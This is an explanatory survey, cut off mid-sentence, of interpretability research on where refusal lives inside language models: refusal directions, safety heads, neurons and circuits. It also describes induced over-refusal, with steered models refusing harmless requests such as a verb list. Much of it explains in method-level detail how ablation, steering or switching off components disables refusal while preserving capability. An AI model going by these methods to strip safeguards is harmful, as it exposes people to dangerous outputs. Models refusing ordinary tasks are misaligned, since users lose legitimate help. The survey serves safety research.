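# How localized refusal is in language models, and what changes when images or speech are added

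## What refusal is and how researchers look for it inside a model

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a request asks. A chat model asked for working malware, for example, will usually apologize and say that it cannot help. Models also decline for other reasons, such as lacking a tool, but most research on how refusal works inside a model concerns requests that could lead to harm. Refusing a harmless request, such as one to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer process, is called over-refusal.

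Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between input and output, and some have looked for the parts that produce refusal. If refusal is localized, meaning it depends on a small, identifiable part of the model, developers could inspect that part and perhaps repair it, but anyone with a copy of the weights could also disable it.

### How training produces refusal

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue documents of every kind, which does little to teach it to refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse later. *RSafe* (2025), a paper on safety filters, sorts developers' safety work into stages. They filter harmful material out of the pretraining text, adjust the model's behavior in post-training, and can add separate classifiers at run time to block inputs or outputs. Those classifiers sit outside the model, so a search through its internals will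 not find them.

Post-training relies mainly on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the chat model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Both methods change the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) treats alignment as a change to the parameters that builds in safety behavior, and reviews attempts to find "safety regions", subsets of the parameters where that behavior might be concentrated.

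However, post-training builds on what the model learned in pretraining. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on an open model with public training checkpoints, measured the difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless text at various points in training, then added that difference to the states of the finished chat model. Differences from late pretraining had a modest effect in the expected direction, and those from any post-training checkpoint had a much stronger one. One reading is that the model already represents harm before safety training, and that safety training ties this representation more firmly to behavior.

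### The parts of a transformer

Chat models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 open chat models with 18 to 80 layers.

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it:

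x(next layer) = x + a + m

where a is the output of the layer's attention component and m that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Because both are simple additions, a researcher can single out one component's contribution and alter it while the rest of the stream passes through, a property on which Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) build in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*.

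Attention moves information between positions. Each attention component consists of several heads, and each head computes a weighted mixture of information from only the current and earlier positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. The entries in the longer list are usually called neurons. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any single channel in the MLP's inner branches, in its output or in the attention output, which gives about a million candidates per model. A safety head or safety neuron is one whose removal measurably lowers refusal of harmful requests. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that reproduces a behavior when researchers neutralize everything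 else.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The template tokens that follow a user's request play a large part in refusal. Developers wrap each user message in a fixed template, with markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These closing markers are the same for every request, but attention has already carried information about the request into their residual streams. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template. According to their summary post of the same title, internal states at the end of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template group by whether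 the model goes on to refuse. Deleting the template tokens made models refuse harmful requests much less often. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that various aligned models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region when making safety decisions.

### The refusal direction and its removal

To find a trace of refusal in the residual stream, researchers usually start with a subtraction. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the state at a chosen layer and token position, and take the difference in means:

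r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Features the two sets share, such as the English language or the template, largely cancel out. The refusal direction remains, along with any other differences between the sets, including unintended differences in style. Arditi and colleagues, whose study introduced the single-direction account of refusal, used 128 requests of each kind.

Directional ablation tests whether behavior depends on such a direction. The researcher scales r to length one and subtracts from a state h its component along r:

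h′ = h − (h·r)r

For example, a stream with only two dimensions might have a state h = (4, 3) and a direction r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component of h along r is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 times r, or (2.88, 3.84), leaves h′ = (1.12, −0.84). The component of h′ along r is 0.672 − 0.672 = 0, and the part of the state perpendicular to r is unchanged.

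Ablation shrinks the state in the example from length 5 to length 1.4. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) rescale the result to its original length, which here would give (4, −3). They also ablate at one layer at a time, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token position.

Researchers also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction, h + kr, to see whether the behavior appears or fades. To remove a single head or neuron, they overwrite its output. Setting the output to zero is simplest, but it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Li and colleagues therefore substitute the neuron's average value on safe requests, which simulates an input that looks safe.

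### Decodability, necessity and sufficiency

These tools answer different questions, and much confusion in the literature comes from taking an answer to one for an answer to another.

Decodability is whether the information can be read from the model's internal states. A researcher tests this by training a probe, a simple classifier, on those states, or just by measuring how far each state extends along r. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. High scores are easy to get, but *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* warns that the AUROC often misleads unless the test requests differ in kind from the training ones, because a probe can pick up surface wording.

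Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to refuse. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech, Foo and Lee could separate harmful from benign requests almost perfectly at every layer of the language model where they intervened (AUROC of at least 0.997). But ablating the direction at layer 8 lowered their measure of refusal by only 0.10, compared with 7.10 at layer 16.

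A part of a model is necessary for refusal if refusal depends on it, and researchers test this by ablating, or removing, the part. A drop in refusal counts as evidence only if removing a random direction or neuron does not cause a similar drop. If refusal does not drop, the part may still contribute to refusal in the intact model, because other parts may compensate for its removal, which researchers call self-repair. A large drop also does not show where the model computes refusal, because a direction at layer 16, for example, may only carry a result computed in earlier layers.

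A part is sufficient for a behavior if adding it produces the behavior. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the states of Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Siu and colleagues use the word in a second sense, calling a set of components sufficient if intervening on it alone reproduces the effect of intervening on the whole stream. They note that a smaller set might also be sufficient.

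The name "refusal direction" is best understood as describing what the direction does, because a direction can pass both causal tests without representing harm. Zhao and colleagues gave models harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models answered "No". Steering along a harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Later work also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, including *HARC* (2026), a training method meant to couple the two directions.

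### How researchers score refusal

All of these experiments need a way to tell whether a model has refused. The simplest is a keyword list. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". But an answer can contain none of these phrases and still be harmless. In their own examples, one altered model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round. Another, asked how to build a bomb, gave a recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. An answer can also open with a stock refusal and then supply the harmful content, in which case the list wrongly counts it as a refusal.

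Classifiers and judge models evaluate the whole answer, but they define harm differently. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 answers to harmful requests, 48 of which a human annotator had labeled as successful attacks. Keyword matching missed 7 of the 48 and wrongly counted 27 others as successes. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used test set, missed 21 and added 6. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and added 45, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The best judge model agreed well with the annotator (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though one annotator's labels are a reference point rather than ground truth. The labels also cover only answers to prompts with an adversarial suffix, so the study did not measure how well the evaluators do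 on answers from models with an ablated refusal direction, the case that matters most for localization.

Judges do better when they only have to decide whether the model declined. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had one model sort responses into direct refusals, indirect refusals and answers. A second judge agreed with it on whether a response was a refusal or an answer in 95.3% of 85,927 cases. Borderline responses are harder to judge. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), which counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, the judge and the human disagreed twice, both times on a response that the judge called a partial refusal and the human called a full one.

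What an ablation seems to remove can depend on how refusal is scored. Li and colleagues disabled safety neurons in ten models and measured the drop in refusal in two ways, with a judge and with keywords. The ratio of the judge's drop to the keyword drop ranged from 0.09 to 1.88. At the low end, the keyword score fell about eleven times as far as the judge's, so those models had mostly lost their stock phrases and kept refusing in other words.

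Many experiments skip the full answer and look at its first token. Foo and Lee define the refusal margin as

G = log Σ exp(z) over refusal openers − log Σ exp(z) over compliance openers

where z is a token's logit, the refusal openers include "I" and "Sorry", and the compliance openers include "Sure" and "Here". A margin of 3 means that the refusal openers are together about twenty times as likely as the compliance openers. The margin is fast and smooth, and it registers changes too small to alter the text. That last property cuts both ways. On 180 answers from Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched a full-text label in 81% of cases, and in only 70% of those where ablation had pushed the margin close to zero. Across models the gap can be wider still. Ablation lowered the margin by similar amounts in Qwen2.5-Omni and in another audio model, DeSTA2.5, but it turned 75% of refusals into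 harmful answers in the former and none in the latter.

A refusal rate on harmful requests alone has a further defect: a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the share of harmful requests refused, H, together with the share of harmless ones, F, and borrow two quantities from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

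In these formulas, z converts a share into units of the standard normal curve. d′ measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, and c is the refusal threshold. If a model refuses 84% of harmful and 16% of harmless requests, d′ is about 2 and c is 0. If those shares rise to 98% and 50%, d′ is still about 2, but c falls to about −1. The model looks safer on the harmful set only because it refuses more requests of both kinds.

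### How image and speech models are built

A model that accepts images or speech usually has a language model at its core, called the backbone. An encoder turns the image or audio into a sequence of vectors, and a connector, often a small network, converts them into vectors the backbone can take as input. The encoder and connector together are called the front end. The backbone processes image or audio positions through the same layers as text positions, and the text positions can attend to them.

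In an adapted model, developers attach the front end to a finished language model. Li and colleagues put Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 in this group. The backbone may then be trained further or left unchanged. DeSTA2.5, for example, keeps its backbone frozen and feeds it a transcript of the speech alongside the audio vectors. Natively multimodal models train on several modalities together, and Li and colleagues include Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Gemma-4-31B among them. This difference matters for refusal because an adapted model's backbone has often learned to refuse from text alone, before it receives any images or sound. Presenting the same request partly as a picture or as speech changes the backbone's internal states. This change is called the activation shift, and it may or may not disrupt what the backbone learned in safety training.

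### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether refusal is sparse or distributed. Arditi and colleagues trace it to one direction, and Li and colleagues to an average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Siu and colleagues recover 88 to 101% of the effect of steering by intervening on 28 to 48% of the attention and MLP components that feed the direction. They conclude that the model does not encode refusal diffusely, although their set still includes more than a quarter of those components. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports evidence for the distributed view. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the most effective direction that left the output coherent undid only 4% of refusals on new requests. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods that each pick the top 1% of neurons for refusal. The two selections overlapped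 by just 3 to 6%, yet either was enough to install refusal, which suggests that several parts of the model carry the behavior redundantly and that no one set is the mechanism.

The other dispute is whether the mechanism stays the same when a model is extended to images or speech. Foo and Lee find that refusal of spoken requests depends on directions inside the backbone and hardly at all on those they tested at the connector. Li and colleagues conclude from ten vision-language models that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request, not on the image. However, they tested harmful requests chosen because models already refused them reliably in text, which left little room for an image to raise refusal further. Zhang and colleagues call Li's conclusion incorrect. They attached a plain white picture to harmful and harmless requests that never mention an image, and the refusal threshold clearly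 moved in 17 of 22 model settings, toward more refusal in ten and toward less in seven.

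## The view that one direction carries refusal

The simplest answer to whether refusal is sparse or distributed is that one direction in the residual stream controls it. Arditi and colleagues argued for this using open chat models from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). The result does not depend on one training method, since Qwen and Yi learned to refuse through fine-tuning and Gemma and Llama through preference optimization.

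### How the researchers chose a direction

The difference in means varies with the layer and with the template token at which researchers measure it, so each model offers many candidate directions. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which makes 160 candidates. To compare them, Arditi and colleagues used 32 further requests of each kind and a quick measure of refusal, the log-odds that the first token opens one:

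log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the total probability of tokens such as the "I" of "I cannot", and log-odds of zero mean that P is one half. The researchers picked the candidate direction whose ablation lowered the log-odds most on harmful requests. Adding the direction also had to raise the log-odds above zero on harmless requests, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction so close to the output might represent little more than the word "I", and removing it would only keep the model from starting its usual refusal.

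The selected directions came from different depths, from layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. In nine of the thirteen models, the selected direction came from the last template token.

### What removal and addition did

The researchers selected the direction for the same effects they set out to show, so they needed to test it on new requests. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 instructions in ten categories such as malware, fraud and disinformation. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction at every layer and token position reduced refusal and produced unsafe answers across the models. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

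The altered Llama 3 8B still repeated the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when the researchers asked it to, so the ablation did not work merely by blocking stock refusal phrases.

Ablation worked far less well on Llama 2 70B when the model had its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), which tells it to avoid harmful content. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, the altered model gave harmful answers to 4.4% with this prompt and 62.9% with no system prompt. For Qwen 72B, whose default prompt has no safety instructions, the figures were 78.0% and 79.2%. Giving Llama 2's prompt to two smaller Qwen models made little difference. Llama 2 can apparently still refuse through some other mechanism when explicitly instructed to.

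To test the reverse, Arditi and colleagues added the direction at a single layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. The models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list present continuous verbs, saying this would be "illegal and unethical". The strength of the effect probably varied between models. On the harmless requests used to select the direction, adding it raised the average log-odds of refusal to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B but only to 0.1, just above even odds, in Llama 3 70B.

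An attack through the prompt gives this view some further support. In Qwen 1.8B, appending a nonsense string to harmful requests stopped the model from refusing and lowered its internal states' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. This evidence comes from only one adversarial string on one model.

General ability mostly survived ablation. On benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and grade-school mathematics, the altered models lost less than 1% on average, with a few exceptions such as Qwen 7B, whose mathematics score fell from 48.1 to 41.8. Ablation has little effect on harmless requests because their states contain little of the direction. Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction instead pushes those states outside the model's normal operating range. On harmless text that Llama 3 8B had written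 itself, ablation raised the prediction error from 0.195 to 0.213, and subtraction raised it to 0.441. Because ablation does so little damage, anyone with a model's weights may be able to disable refusal while keeping most of the model's usefulness.

TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, was the only benchmark on which all thirteen altered models did worse than the originals, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the altered version speculated about the government's motives.

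### What the claim covers

On this view, a single direction is necessary for refusal, because ablating it at every layer and position stops the model from refusing, and sufficient for it, because adding it at one layer makes the model refuse.

Neither result identifies the heads, neurons and connections that write the direction into the residual stream, or shows that refusal is located in one layer. The researchers measured the direction at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B but removed it at every layer. They describe their work as an existence proof, so other directions may have similar effects, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against reducing refusal to a single direction.

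### The direction before safety training

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measured how closely it aligned with the states of the corresponding base model, which had been pretrained but not trained for chat. Alignment was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists.

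This comparison shows only that the information is present. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested whether base models use it. On average, their three base models already refused 48% of harmful requests, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's direction to the base model raised refusal of harmful requests above 88%, and ablating it nearly eliminated refusal. But the LLaMA 1 7B base model refused about half of the harmful requests, and ablating the direction hardly changed that.

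LLaMA 1 is also the only one of the three models whose pretraining data certainly predates ChatGPT. Readers of the post pointed out that the newer "base" models may have learned from chatbot transcripts, synthetic instructions or filtered text. One of the researchers replied that Pythia 12B, an older model, refused 13% of harmful requests, so some tendency to refuse seems to come from ordinary web text. However, the clearest evidence that safety training reuses the same direction comes from the newer models, whose pretraining may have included something like safety training.

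Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the reverse transfer, from base model to chat model. They extracted a direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and ablated it in the chat version, whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell only from 98% to 95%. Ablating the chat model's own direction lowered the rate to 1%. The two directions had very low cosine similarity, meaning they were nearly perpendicular.

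These findings are compatible because a base model's states can differ along the chat model's direction even if the base model's own harmful-minus-harmless difference points mostly elsewhere. The results in *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* also suggest that safety training builds on an existing representation of harm, though training apparently selects or reshapes part of it. Calling the direction "reused" is too strong if that means safety training leaves it unchanged.

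### Later chat models and other architectures

The same experiment by Du and colleagues cleanly replicated the original result on a newer model. Besides the drop to 1% under ablation, adding the direction raised refusal of harmless requests from 0% to 100%. In a sibling model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, the model's own direction was sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Adding it again produced refusal of every harmless request, but ablating it lowered refusal of harmful requests only from 99% to 79%.

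*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B and another from the newer Qwen3-8B, then uses steering and ablation to check that each behaves as expected. These checks test a tool and are not a full replication, but they suggest that the method has become routine.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether the refusal direction depends on the transformer design. They studied Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which passes information along the text through a running state instead of attention. They ran the same prompts through a transformer and Falcon-Mamba, fitted a map from the transformer's internal states to Falcon-Mamba's, and used it to transfer the refusal direction. Removing the transferred direction made Falcon-Mamba answer requests it would otherwise refuse, about as often as removing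 its own direction did. A random direction had a much smaller effect. The transfer worked less well in RWKV-6, which uses a third design.

They found that, in their transformers, a direction measured at the output of an attention component could strengthen refusal, while one measured in the accumulated residual stream made the text degenerate. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier work of Du and colleagues, who measured their direction in the accumulated stream of the same Llama model and induced refusal every time. The scoring may explain the difference, because Du and colleagues looked for refusal phrases at the start of the answer, which would miss garbled text after a stock opening.

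A single direction can also help explain why refusal fails. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful requests into 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of them in widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese, and with over 70% in languages with less training data. In a middle group of languages, which includes Turkish and Swahili, a probe could still detect harmfulness in the model's states, but the states did not extend far enough along the English refusal direction. The researchers infer that the refusal mechanism is intact but not triggered, though this part of their evidence is geometric rather than causal.

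Ablating the refusal direction does not always stop refusals, even in ordinary chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of ablation at a range of strengths, in both conversation and tool use. Refusals in conversation often continued at every usable strength, while refusals in tool use stopped at lower strengths.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so whether they refuse can be determined at many more points. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) extracted two directions from each of four reasoning models, one from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. They ablated each direction and tested the models on 24 requests that all four normally refuse. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a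 specific and convincing harmful answer.

| Model | Mean score, end-of-prompt direction | Mean score, chain-of-thought direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Ablation weakened refusal in every model, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also reduced performance more, with scores on reasoning benchmarks typically falling by 5 to 30% of their original value. However, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports no single direction whose ablation coherently weakens refusal in GPT-OSS-20B on a more varied set of requests.

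Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how the chain of thought affects steering away from refusal. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refuses. The steered model complied with 39% of the requests when they kept its original reasoning, 70% when it had no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering. Inserting that new reasoning into the unsteered model still produced 48% compliance.

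The direction therefore strongly affects this model, but much of the effect passes through the text the model writes for itself. An account limited to the residual stream at the end of the prompt would leave that out. The 94% also contrasts with the low score of 0.29 for the end-of-prompt direction in the same model. The two experiments differ in the intervention (steering versus ablation), the requests and the scoring, so they do not settle how much a single direction can do in this model.

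### Whether the direction carries more than refusal

Nearly all of this work is open to the objection that the difference in means also includes any other contrast between the two sets of prompts. In the original study, a typical harmful prompt is a request for a virus that destroys data, and a typical harmless one is a request for two benefits of going to college. These differ in topic and wording as well as in whether a model will refuse.

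The causal tests address part of the objection. If the direction mostly encoded topic or style, adding it should change the subject or tone of an answer, but it instead made a model call a list of verbs unethical. Ablating the direction also has little effect on responses to harmless requests, which limits how much unrelated information it can carry.

Choosing different prompts also helps. Yamaguchi and colleagues took one pool of harmful and borderline requests and contrasted those a model consistently refused with those it consistently answered. This removes much of the difference in style, though the refused requests were presumably still more harmful. Bosco and Srinivasan tested a harm probe on prompts matched for sentence structure and wording. A classifier limited to surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while the probe scored 0.99, so models clearly represent harm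 separately from wording. But they used the matched prompts only for the probe, and still derived the refusal direction by contrasting harmful prompts with Alpaca prompts.

Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, but harm is harder to rule out. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that harm and refusal can be separated, but a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts may still mix them, in proportions that depend on the layer and token where researchers measure it.

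## The view that a few heads, neurons and connections produce refusal

Some parts of the model must write the refusal direction into the residual stream, and others must turn it into the words of a refusal. Several groups have looked for these parts and report that there are only a few. The percentages they report are hard to compare because one group counts whole layer components, another counts single connections, and the groups test the parts in different ways.

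### Attention and MLP components

Siu and colleagues used the coarsest unit, the whole attention or MLP component of a layer. In each of four models, they found the layer at which ablating the refusal direction produced the largest share of harmful answers. They then ablated the direction from the separate outputs of the components before that layer, instead of from the whole stream. Starting with all of these components, they repeatedly dropped the one that mattered least to the intervention, until dropping another would have lowered the share of harmful answers by more than five percentage points.

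This left 11 of 39 components in Qwen3-4B, 10 of 35 in Mistral Small 3.2, 11 of 29 in Phi-4-mini and 13 of 27 in Gemma 2 2B (the totals include the token embedding). As a check, the researchers intervened only on the components they had dropped. This succeeded 1.6% of the time in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi, so the selected components account for nearly all of the effect in those models. It succeeded 17.8% of the time in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen, so the dropped components in those two models evidently write a usable part of the direction too.

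The sets contain a third to a half of the components, which is a lot to call "sparse". The word fits attention better than the MLPs. In Mistral, the set contains 2 of the 17 attention components but 8 of the 17 MLPs, all in consecutive layers up to the point of measurement. In Phi, it contains 2 of the 14 attention components and 9 of the 14 MLPs. The size also depends on the stopping rules. Other settings gave sets of 20 to 56% of the components, and the smallest of these were clearly less effective. At the start of the search, leaving out any single component made almost no difference. Individual components became important only after the researchers had excluded their substitutes.

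The attention components seem to be mainly responsible for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Their outputs tend to align with the refusal direction for harmful requests and to be orthogonal or opposed to it for harmless ones, whereas MLP outputs tend to align with it for both. The selected components together account for only 50 to 63% of the direction, and many small contributions make up the rest.

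Siu and colleagues also report sparsity among the dimensions of the stream. They kept only the refusal direction's largest entries, enough to cover 95% of its squared length. This took 51 to 54% of the dimensions and preserved 86 to 99% of the effect. However, a direction with entries drawn at random from a normal distribution would need about 55%, so the result is weak evidence that refusal occupies special dimensions. As a control, they randomly rotated the direction and repeated the procedure, which left 0.6 to 11.2% of the effect. But a randomly rotated direction is no longer the refusal direction, so it should have little effect whether or not particular dimensions matter.

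### Attention heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, made an early attempt to find the individual heads that matter for refusal. They studied Vicuna-7b-v1.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. By their estimate, testing every head by generating full answers would have taken about 850 hours on one GPU. They devised a quicker score, Ships (Safety Head Important Score), that took 6:

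Ships(q, h) = D(p(q) ‖ p(q without h))

Here p(q) is the model's output distribution for a harmful request q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution without head h differs from the original. A safety-trained model nearly always refuses such requests, so the researchers took a large change as a sign that the model was shifting toward answering.

A head's score on a set of requests is the sum of the angles between the main patterns of variation in the model's final-layer states with the head and those without it. A search procedure called Sahara uses this score to assemble a group of heads. It picks the head whose ablation changes the states most, keeps that head ablated while it looks for the next, and usually stops at five or fewer.

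When Zhou and colleagues ablated the top-scoring head for each request, the average share of harmful answers rose from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna. When they chose heads for a whole dataset instead, ablating one head raised Llama 2's share by 58 to 63 percentage points, and ablating three raised it by 68 to 72. The effect declined beyond three heads, as ablating too many can make the model produce nonsense. Most heads had a negligible effect when ablated alone.

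These results depend heavily on the kind of ablation. The researchers made a head spread its attention evenly over the current and all earlier tokens, so it could no longer pick out particular words. When they instead shrank the outputs of heads almost to zero, ablating up to five heads chosen for a dataset raised the share of harmful answers by at most 3 percentage points. Few heads ranked in the top ten under both kinds of ablation.

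Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract harmful features from the request, and that redundancy can hide the loss of a head's output. Another possibility is that a head with evenly spread attention still writes an average of the prompt into the residual stream, which could disrupt refusal even if refusal does not depend on that head. The most influential head in Llama 2 is in one of the first layers, where a disturbance can affect every later layer. Since the search found no head whose output was consistently needed, the evidence that a single head is necessary for refusal is weaker than the 64% suggests.

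The study also compared Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which share the base model Llama-2-7b. Their ten highest-scoring heads overlapped considerably under both kinds of ablation. A safety-trained model remained nearly as safe when the researchers replaced its attention weights with those of its base model. The relevant attention behavior therefore seems to come from pretraining, and safety training probably made its decisive changes elsewhere, most likely in the MLPs.

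### Neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the MLPs and counted each entry of the expanded inner vector as one neuron. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then trained them further on preferences for harmless answers. For each neuron, they computed a change score:

s = √(mean of (a₁ − a₂)²)

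where a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's activations before and after the safety training, measured on the same text, and the mean runs over all tokens of the answers.

They then tested the highest-scoring neurons by copying their activations from the safety-trained model into the model without safety training, token by token, as it wrote an answer. Copying 20,000 neurons (5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. Copying randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no effect. The neurons found in five training runs with different random seeds overlapped by more than 95%. A later version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also gives the share of neurons as about 5%.

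However, these figures measure safety in general, not refusal specifically. Chen and colleagues scored answers with a cost model, which rates harmfulness, so a harmless reply can score well without refusing anything. The 90% figure also comes from only one test set. On HarmBench, their scores imply that copying the neurons recovered 71 to 82% of the improvement from safety training.

The experiment's design also partly determined its result, because the safety training could only rescale activations inside the MLPs. Any improvement had to come from changes there, so the experiment cannot show that neurons matter more than attention heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers often retrain all of a model's weights, and that the effect of doing so on safety neurons is unknown.

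The neurons also don't seem specific to safety. When the researchers trained models for helpfulness instead, about 15,000 of the neurons that changed most were also in the safety set. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the helpful model into the safe one made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. Both goals apparently rely on the same neurons but need different activations, which might explain why safety training often makes models somewhat less helpful. In Llama 2, the top safety neurons promote words for food, conjunctions or closing brackets, which have no visible connection to harm.

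Other studies report fewer neurons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, put the share below 1%, and *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that regulates safety across several languages. Li and colleagues found fewer still, an average of 88 per model, even though they define a neuron more broadly. Zhou and colleagues changed 0.018% of parameters, in three heads, and compare this with about 5% for Chen's neurons and for an earlier method by Wei and colleagues (2024). But the share of parameters changed doesn't measure how much of the model produces refusal, because a small change can disturb many later computations.

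In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched heads and neurons together in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They gave each head and neuron an on-off switch and trained the switches on 100 examples without changing the model's weights. In Llama, turning off 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the share rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 5.5 points, so the intervention affected more than refusal.

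The researchers also ran the search with one kind of unit at a time. The model gave harmful answers in 60.2% of cases with 8.9% of the heads turned off, and in 96.1% with 0.32% of the neurons turned off. Refusal in this model appears to depend more on neurons than on heads, although a trained search may simply be better at finding a damaging set of small units than of large ones.

### Connections

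To study how components work together, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, counted edges in Qwen2.5-7B. An edge is what one component's output contributes to a later component's input. They split the model at layer 15, where they measured the refusal direction, and looked for two kinds of circuit. In a reconstruction circuit, edges before layer 15 rebuild the refusal coordinate, which is the size of the state's projection onto the refusal direction. In a transmission circuit, edges from layer 15 onward carry a change in that coordinate to the output.

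To evaluate a reconstruction circuit, they compared a clean run, in which the model reads a harmful request normally, with a corrupt run, in which they ablated the refusal direction throughout the model. They then mixed the two and calculated

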